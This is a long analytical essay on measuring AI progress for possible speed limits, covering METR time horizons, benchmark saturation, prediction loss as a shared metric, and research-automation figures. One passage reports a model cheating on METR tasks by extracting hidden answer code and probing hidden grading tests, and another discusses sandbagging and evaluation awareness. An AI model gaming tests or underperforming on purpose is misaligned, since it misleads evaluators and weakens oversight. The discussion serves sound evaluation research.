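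METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates an AI agent's time horizon. The tasks mainly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

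A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. If its odds are 1 to 1 on four-hour tasks, they are 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on one-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80 per cent horizon is one hour.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that nobody has the figures for 95 or 99 per cent. METR replies that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It adds that the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are very similar.

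*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and later found that it was doubling faster.

The size of the measured speed-up depends on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. As a result, METR (2026) cut its figure for the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from roughly 10-fold to 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

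Epoch's index gives a rough check. When Epoch launched it, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still holds, a rise of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

### When the long tasks ran out

When an ordinary test saturates, progress appears to have stopped. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88 and 93 per cent. Lee points out that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93. A speed limit based on MMLU would now allow almost any improvement.

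When scores are near the top of a test's range, small errors have large effects on an index. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50 to 51 per cent corresponds to about 0.2 points of ability, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent corresponds to more than 3 points.

METR's scale fails in a different way, by running short of tasks that the leading models fail. METR needs such tasks to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By early 2026 the hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of them. METR's 95 per cent interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, equivalent to about eleven months of progress if the length doubles every 89 days. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. His colleague Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate,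 then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. *How to game the METR plot* had already criticised the scale for having only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models.

METR (2026) called its enlarged task collection "nearly saturated" in February, and since May it has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks off work to do one.

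In June, METR (2026) reported catching GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it tried to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

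| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. If a law had set a ceiling of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied under the usual rule but exceeded the ceiling by a factor of eleven if cheating counted as success. Either reading is defensible. Finding a loophole is not the skill the task was meant to test, but a model that finds one may be dangerous for that reason.

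In November, METR released a new collection with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The new tasks make the scale usable again for now, but at this rate a one-week horizon would grow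 to about ten weeks in a year, so METR would soon need longer tasks again.

### The software around the model

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with its standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

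The foundation uses 62.7 per cent for comparisons with other models. A regulator who wants to treat companies alike would make the same choice. But a company that uses a model in-house will run it with the best software available, so the higher score is a better measure of what the company can do with it. If the higher score counts, a model can exceed a ceiling months after training ends because someone has written better software for it. METR tries different software on a small set of tasks, picks the most suitable, and then runs the main test. A rule could copy this, with a fixed budget for the search and a new test whenever a developer makes a major change.

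### Scores that are too high or too low

Companies now compete for high scores, and the Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other on METR's chart. The usual worry is that this competition will lead developers to train models on material that resembles the test. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. Keeping tests private makes such training harder, and METR runs its private tasks only where the company hosting the model keeps no data. But outsiders then have to trust the organisation that wrote the tests.

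Under a limit, a company close to the ceiling would want a low score, and keeping the tests private would not stop it from getting one. The company could supply weaker software, allow too little computation per task or train the model to do badly on anything that looks like an evaluation. The model might also underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Some of the most capable models can recognise when they are being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. This is concerning, but it does not show that the model lowered its score.

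An evaluator can respond by fine-tuning the model on solved examples of similar tasks before the test. If the model already has the ability, its score should jump after far less training than it would need to learn the skill from scratch. The evaluator needs access to the weights or to the developer's training tools, and the method is weakest on the hardest tasks, where good solutions are scarce. Reinforcement learning doesn't need solved examples, but it works by rewarding success, so it has nothing to reward if the model deliberately fails every time. A success proves that the model can do a task, but a failure may have many explanations, so tests are better at showing that a company has crossed a ceiling than that it has stayed below one.

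### Testing before training ends

A capability score requires a model to test, but evaluators can test one before its training ends. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and an evaluator could test one each time the run's compute doubles, for example. A rule could then make the next stage of training conditional on the result.

METR's capability tests involve about a thousand attempts per model and usually take at least one to two weeks in all. The frontier moves by only about half a point on Epoch's index in two weeks, but a single model in the middle of training may improve much faster. Either the developer would have to pause training at each checkpoint to wait for results, leaving expensive chips idle or moving them to other work, or the regulator would have to set the ceiling low enough to leave a safety margin.

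Another disadvantage of pretraining checkpoints is that a base model may fail tasks it could do after post-training. Fine-tuning before the test helps here too, but a short round can't show everything that months of post-training will add.

### Test scores and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. He cites data that OpenAI and Google published on how agents perform inside the two companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from Epoch's index and METR's scale were 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

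A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would matter little for a measure of pace. If real work lagged behind the benchmark by a factor of 33 and both doubled every four months, real work would reach each level about 20 months later but improve at the same speed. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict.

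According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. A curve of METR's type drawn through each month's two figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6. On the same curves, the 80 per cent horizon barely rose, from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough, especially at 80 per cent, which is far outside the range of the data. But it suggests that agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, and that Naam's result depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

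The mix of tasks may have changed as well. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent that involved writing code to run and serve models. If the two kinds were equally common, the overall rate would be 52 per cent. If researchers then came to trust the agents with more of the difficult code, and monitoring fell to a quarter of the tasks, the rate would drop to about 39 per cent without any change in the model. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

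Part of the gap in level was also predictable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but replies that his gaps are much larger than tenfold.

METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. This fits Pachocki's remark that current training favours abilities that are easy to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scores very well on tests, but Zvi reports mostly negative feedback from users in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, partly because the model struggles to work out what they want.

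Naam argues convincingly that a time horizon does not measure how much real work AI can take over. His claim that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest is weaker, because it rests on a few months of data with a changing mix of tasks. If he is right, a limit on benchmark growth would stop companies before their models' practical ability justified it. Success rates on real work would be no easier to regulate, because a company chooses its agents' tasks and could lower the rate by assigning harder ones.

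### The five test cases

Capability scores account for a better method correctly, because they rise only when the developer uses it to build a more capable model. A wasted run doesn't raise the best score, however much it cost, although measurement error could make a failed model score a point or two higher than its predecessor.

Better post-training raises the score just as better pretraining would. But the score may overstate the improvement if the developer has concentrated on tasks like those in the tests.

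A model kept in-house counts only if the developer tests it and reports the result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic used the company's own variant of the index and estimated a 1.9-fold speedup with unreleased models included, compared with 1.7-fold in an earlier company estimate without them.

If a company copies a rival's model through distillation, the company's own score rightly jumps, while the best score in the industry doesn't change. But a copy can learn to answer common kinds of test questions correctly without matching the original on other tasks, so its score may overstate how far the company has caught up.

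## Prediction loss as a shared measure

Prediction loss can be measured using only text that the model has not seen, while capability tests need a steady supply of tasks that the best models still fail. OpenAI has long used prediction loss to judge its own base models, and in November 2026 proposed it as a shared measure for all frontier developers.

### How developers calculate it

To measure prediction loss, a developer runs a base model through a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The developer then takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses its sign, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

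prediction loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat", and the next three tokens are "on", "the" and "mat".

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| on | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| mat | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The last column adds up to 3.22, so the loss is about 1.07. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero. A single poorly predicted token can raise the loss a lot, as "mat" does here by contributing more than 70 per cent of the total.

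Researchers also call this number log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and here it is about 2.9. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program that gives a token probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits. Likely tokens therefore take up little space. A loss of 1.07 corresponds to about 1.55 bits per token.

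### From tokens to bytes

Companies split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer pieces of text, so the same file becomes fewer tokens and each one is harder to guess. The loss per token then rises even if the model predicts the file as a whole equally well.

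In the invented example below, one predictor handles the same 16,000-byte file with two tokenizers. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a plain English letter takes one.)

| | Longer tokens | Shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the file | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Loss for the whole file | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.289 |

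The last row comes from a simple conversion:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A rule that prohibited a loss below 0.70 per token would allow the left-hand version and forbid the right-hand one, although they predict the file equally well. A company at 0.70 with 4 bytes per token could also switch to a tokenizer that averages 4.6 bytes per token and report about 0.81. Bits per byte would be the same in both cases. A limit shared between companies would therefore have to use that unit or require a common tokenizer.

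### Forecasting the loss of a large run

Prediction loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. Researchers describe the pattern with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of earlier runs. A common one is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of size or data would remove. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents from smaller runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the training data grow, so a developer who increases only one of them soon gains very little.

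Suppose a developer always divides its compute well between model size and training data, the loss floor is 0.50, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above that floor.

| Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.00 |
| 10 units | 0.90 |
| 100 units | 0.82 |
| 1,000 units | 0.76 |
| 10,000 units | 0.70 |

The developer could do the three smallest runs, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of the largest run before paying for it. It can also measure the loss throughout the large run and compare it with the forecast. This makes loss more convenient than capability tests, because an inspector could ask for the expected final loss in advance and the developer could stop the run if the loss reached a limit.

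These forecasts assume that the developer's methods and data stay the same. If either improves, the developer has to refit the curve, because the old constants would predict too high a loss. The law also doesn't explain why the loss falls as it does. Mircea and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, look for an explanation in what happens inside the model during training.

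Developers can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion with the team that trained that model, quotes one speaker on the two defining features of the GPT series: developers could predict the test loss, and a lower loss brought greater intelligence in ways the speaker called intangible and mysterious.

### Pachocki's argument

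In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki begins his case for a shared limit with the claim that pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw it out. Each large fall in loss brought abilities that nobody had trained for directly. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 could reason productively in words. OpenAI then built its reasoning models on that last ability.

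Experiments on smaller models support part of this claim. Across 74 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, perplexity strongly predicted how well models learned from examples, regardless of model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses loss to study when new abilities appear, after other researchers had found that smaller models could have these abilities too.

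But thezvi points out that a correlation between loss and ability is unsurprising when everything about the models improves over time. The fall in loss need not have caused the jump in mathematics that Pachocki describes. Post-training also improved over the same years, and outsiders looking at a single company's models can't easily separate its effect from that of better prediction.

Pachocki's next premise is that loss will stay informative after today's tests have saturated. This is plausible because a developer can keep the same text for years and models will still make mistakes on it. However, an average over millions of tokens is a poor guide to any particular ability. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden advances happen often during training but that a single loss figure does not show them. Pachocki himself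 says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly, in a remark quoted by thezvi, that nobody on Earth had predicted it. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could not have used the scaling law to work out where to put the limit.

The argument is urgent because AI is doing more of the research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could change just as abruptly, perhaps as soon as 2027, because people in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to keep pace. Loss would reflect such a change whether people or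 AI systems found the new methods.

He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He also wants developers to have shared rules for testing models beyond the next threshold, and for attacking one another's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), by the time they first use such models.

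Since a lower loss is better, the "ceiling" on ability would be a minimum permitted loss. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not set the first limit, leaving the companies to agree on the number. He also does not say how anyone would decide that a new monitoring method works.

His proposal amounts to a series of ceilings on the level of ability, so the overall pace would depend on how far apart companies set the ceilings and how long each milestone took.

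### Thirteen base models

OpenAI measured the 13 base models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki gives a few of the values in words. The third column below converts each loss into e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

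| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small changes in prediction loss apparently accompany very large changes in what a model can do. This makes the loss a compact measure, but small errors in it matter. An error of 0.02 is as large as the whole range of losses in which Pachocki expects the next transformation.

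Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the points. The slope is 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as steep. They left one unreleased internal model out of the fit, although it appears on the chart.

Forecasts differ greatly depending on which of these two rates is used. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68, the far end of Pachocki's window, would take 3.6 years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

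Neither line represents a steady speed. The "slow rate" of 0.022 a year is an average of one quick step and a long period of little change. Over four years it adds up to about 0.09, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. According to thezvi, the chart then shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

Thezvi reads the loss of GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, as similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in 2026. If that reading is right, the models between them were worse predictors, and part of the fall in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 only returned it to the level GPT-4.5 had already reached. A measure of the frontier should track the lowest loss so far. An analyst who did this would find a later or smaller acceleration than one who fitted a line through every release.

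### Why the fall became steeper

One possible cause of the acceleration is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. But that estimate concerns another company and its models' results on well-defined tasks, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of its own pretraining.

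In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the discussion site LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, the company could then apply all the methods it had found in the meantime and use computing power that had been waiting for a successful recipe. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Large pretraining runs usually take three or four months by outside estimates, so gw thinks a few overlapping runs could fit into the five or six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra.

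This explanation fits the long flat stretch well and agrees with Pachocki's footnote. gw calls it the hypothesis others need to beat, without claiming to have proved it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

It also suggests a rate between METR's two. Gw guesses that the model behind the mathematics results was GPT-6.2 Astra or shared its pretraining. GPT-6.2 came out three years and eight months after GPT-4, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over that time averages about 0.04 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would need about a year and a half to go from 0.76 to 0.70. If the fast rate only reflects a backlog, progress should return towards roughly this rate once the company has used the backlog up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fall should continue or get steeper. OpenAI's next few base models will be much better evidence on this than the existing 13.

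The chart's shape could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and thezvi doubts it but concedes it is possible because OpenAI's held-out text is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in most tests, since every model predicts the same text and an unusual passage affects all their scores. But the sample may overrepresent a kind of code that recent models have learned well.

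OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024, and thezvi notes a worry that the chart does not correct for the change. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on this code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. This would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and could make the early line too flat, but it could not explain the steep fall in 2026 if all the recent models use the same tokenizer.

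Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the explanations. The recent models would lie further along an old scaling curve if OpenAI mainly used more compute, and below it if OpenAI found better methods or data, with or without help from AI.

### Microsoft's figure and Anthropic's silence

Microsoft was the first developer other than OpenAI to report a figure on OpenAI's test. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that a model he called MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Thezvi quotes him explaining that the two numbers are comparable because Microsoft used the same test text, with OpenAI's permission, and the same tokenizer.

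Few other companies could repeat this. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its models and other intellectual property until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Suleyman called the access a special case. He suggested bits per byte and different test texts for comparisons with other laboratories.

The disclosure shows how companies could be compared on a shared measure. Microsoft's model trails the one that solved the mathematical problems by 0.059 in prediction loss. That gap is about four and a half months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, or 2.7 years at the earlier one. Converting the gap into time depends on the same unresolved question as OpenAI's own forecast.

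Some of the data needed for Raschka's missing chart is also available. Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained a model named MAI-Base-2, presumably the same one, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or almost 15 million chip-hours. The model uses 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Equivalent figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would show which company used less compute to reach that loss.

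OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publication the most important thing the company had put out in a while. Cotra described perplexity as a natural quantity to track and build limits around. Another METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was unsure perplexity was the right measure for pacing. Tenobrus still preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

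Thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own prediction losses, even if outsiders could not compare them with OpenAI's. The trend within one company would still be useful, because its tokenizer and test text could stay the same. He added that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and might be unable to release the figures until its legally sensitive "quiet period" ended on 14 December. Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations.

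### What text to test on

Even with a common tokenizer, the loss depends on how closely a model's training data resemble the test text. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has become more capable elsewhere. Patel and Han ran into this problem when they compared training data from different years. They decided that they could not use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, although this made their results noisier.

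Pachocki concedes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their loss on it would be a poor guide to their other abilities, and that losses on general text would be better for comparing them with modern models. He chose code because OpenAI relies most on code losses. He also believes that companies committed to transparency could find ways to compare their base models, but he doesn't describe one.

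A broader test would help, and researchers have already built one that measures how well models predict each of 546 kinds of English text and code. They found that models trained only on a general crawl of the web predicted some kinds unusually badly, and that a few very common strings of text dominated the average. A shared limit could use separate losses for subjects such as mathematics, code and biology, but someone would have to decide how to weight them, and the measure would be less simple.

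Private code is useful as test text because other people's copies of it are unlikely to turn up in the training data. If the test text leaks into training, a model can memorise it and get a low loss without becoming more capable. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote a member of OpenAI's team as saying that, for this reason, the internal codebase was still their best held-out test. The team joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

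A limit would give companies a strong reason to keep the test text out of their training data, which reverses the usual worry about leaks. A company whose model had memorised the text would look more advanced than it was and reach the limit sooner. A company might also remove any material similar to the test. Testing on many kinds of text would discourage this, because the company would have to give up useful training data in every field.

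### Abilities that appear after pretraining

The most serious weakness Pachocki concedes in prediction loss as a measure is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. This helps explain how OpenAI's models improved so much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while their pretraining loss barely changed for most of that time.

The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models appeared in three of its four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on such tasks. The gains after pretraining were therefore large but uneven, and a limit on loss would have missed all of them.

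If post-training only draws out abilities that the base model already has, a limit on the base model may also limit what anyone can get from it. But a regulator would need to know how high that bound is, and in 2023 nobody could have told from GPT-4's loss how much reasoning models would later achieve at almost the same loss. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" is important because a loss limit without a second measure would not restrict post-training, which is how OpenAI made most of its progress for nearly three years.

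A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model either. GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, but thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that he still worked mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is only slight evidence against loss as a measure of danger, because a model that is awkward to use as an assistant can still be good at research.

### How far away the floor is

Prediction loss on code has a floor because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable, that no model could predict. The height of that floor is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement each drop in loss represents.

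A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.50, and 55 per cent if it is 0.65. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. Unless its methods improved, the developer would need about 15 times as much compute to achieve this fall with a floor of 0.50, and about 3,400 times as much with a floor of 0.65.

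Scaling laws can estimate the floor on prediction loss only by extending a curve far beyond the runs used to fit it. Slightly different curves can fit those runs equally well but imply quite different floors. A regulator could avoid relying on such an estimate by setting one limit at a time and studying what models can do just short of it.

### The five test cases

If a developer uses a better method to build an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same. If the developer uses its full budget with the new method, the loss falls. Both results are correct, and neither requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

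Better post-training is the clearest failure, since the base model stays the same and so does its loss.

A wasted training run shows no progress if its prediction loss is no lower than that of earlier runs. But the measure can mislead, because a run can lower the loss without producing the most useful model. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the base models OpenAI released over the following months. GPT-5 still outperformed it at coding and search.

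The developer of an in-house model knows its loss before anyone has used the model, and even before training ends. OpenAI included an unreleased model in its chart, which shows that a company can report the loss without giving customers access to the model. Outsiders learn the loss only if the company discloses it.

When a company copies a rival's model through distillation, the best loss in the industry rightly doesn't fall. The measure should show a large jump for the company that made the copy, but it may not. If the company trains an existing base model on the rival's answers during post-training, the base model's loss doesn't change, however much the finished product improves.

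## The speed of research inside the laboratories

Prediction loss and capability scores describe models that already exist. Some researchers would rather measure the work that produces the next model, because AI systems now do part of it. If AI makes researchers faster, models can improve faster even if training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. METR believes this is happening at Anthropic and is "confident" that the company's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

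### Share, output and progress

Research automation is the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI systems do. Researcher uplift is how much more a person gets done with AI than without it. The gain in the rate of progress is how much faster a company's models improve now than before. These three quantities can differ widely, though people often treat them as the same.

Suppose a researcher spends five hours of a ten-hour day writing code and five on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The same work then takes five and a half hours, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast (10 ÷ 5.5). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

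overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That part 2× faster | That part 10× faster | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |

The work that AI does not speed up sets the limit in the last column, so equal increases in AI's share of the work produce very unequal increases in speed. If AI's part took no time, increasing its share from 40 to 50 per cent would raise the speedup from 1.7 to 2, and increasing it from 80 to 90 per cent would raise the speedup from 5 to 10.

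### What the companies count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that the index rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, based on ratings by its own models. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

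The index leaves out work that people lead with Claude's help. If Claude's 26 per cent on the index corresponded to 26 per cent of working time, and that work now took no time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mostly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. The index could therefore stay low while research sped up a great deal.

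OpenAI's September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday also describes how work is divided between agents and people. If agent and human workdays counted equally, agents would account for about three quarters of the total. But a company can give agents experiments that it would never have paid a person to run, so the ratio could triple without research going three times as fast. OpenAI also announced that month that it had an "automated research intern", a term that describes a system's ability rather than the speed of research. OpenAI defines it as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities.

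The largest published figure is for code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic itself thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives several possible reasons. Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. People also produce code they would never have written by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Some people may also write more code because they enjoy doing it with AI.

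### From code to progress

Kwa also worked out what the eightfold rise would mean if the new code were as good as the old. He used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, which gives

researcher uplift = (rise in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI didn't help with anything else, their total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

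This result is inconsistent with the strict form of Amdahl's law. If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who spend half their time coding could at most double their output of both. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that the proportions are flexible, so that researchers benefit somewhat from extra code even without more of the other work. His estimate hardly changes across a wide range of assumptions about how flexible the proportions are. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, and his central estimate is about 2.5. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If much of the extra code is waste, the eightfold rise is only weak evidence that the proportions are flexible.

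Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, so uplift is not yet a rate of progress. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speedup = (speedup of research labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

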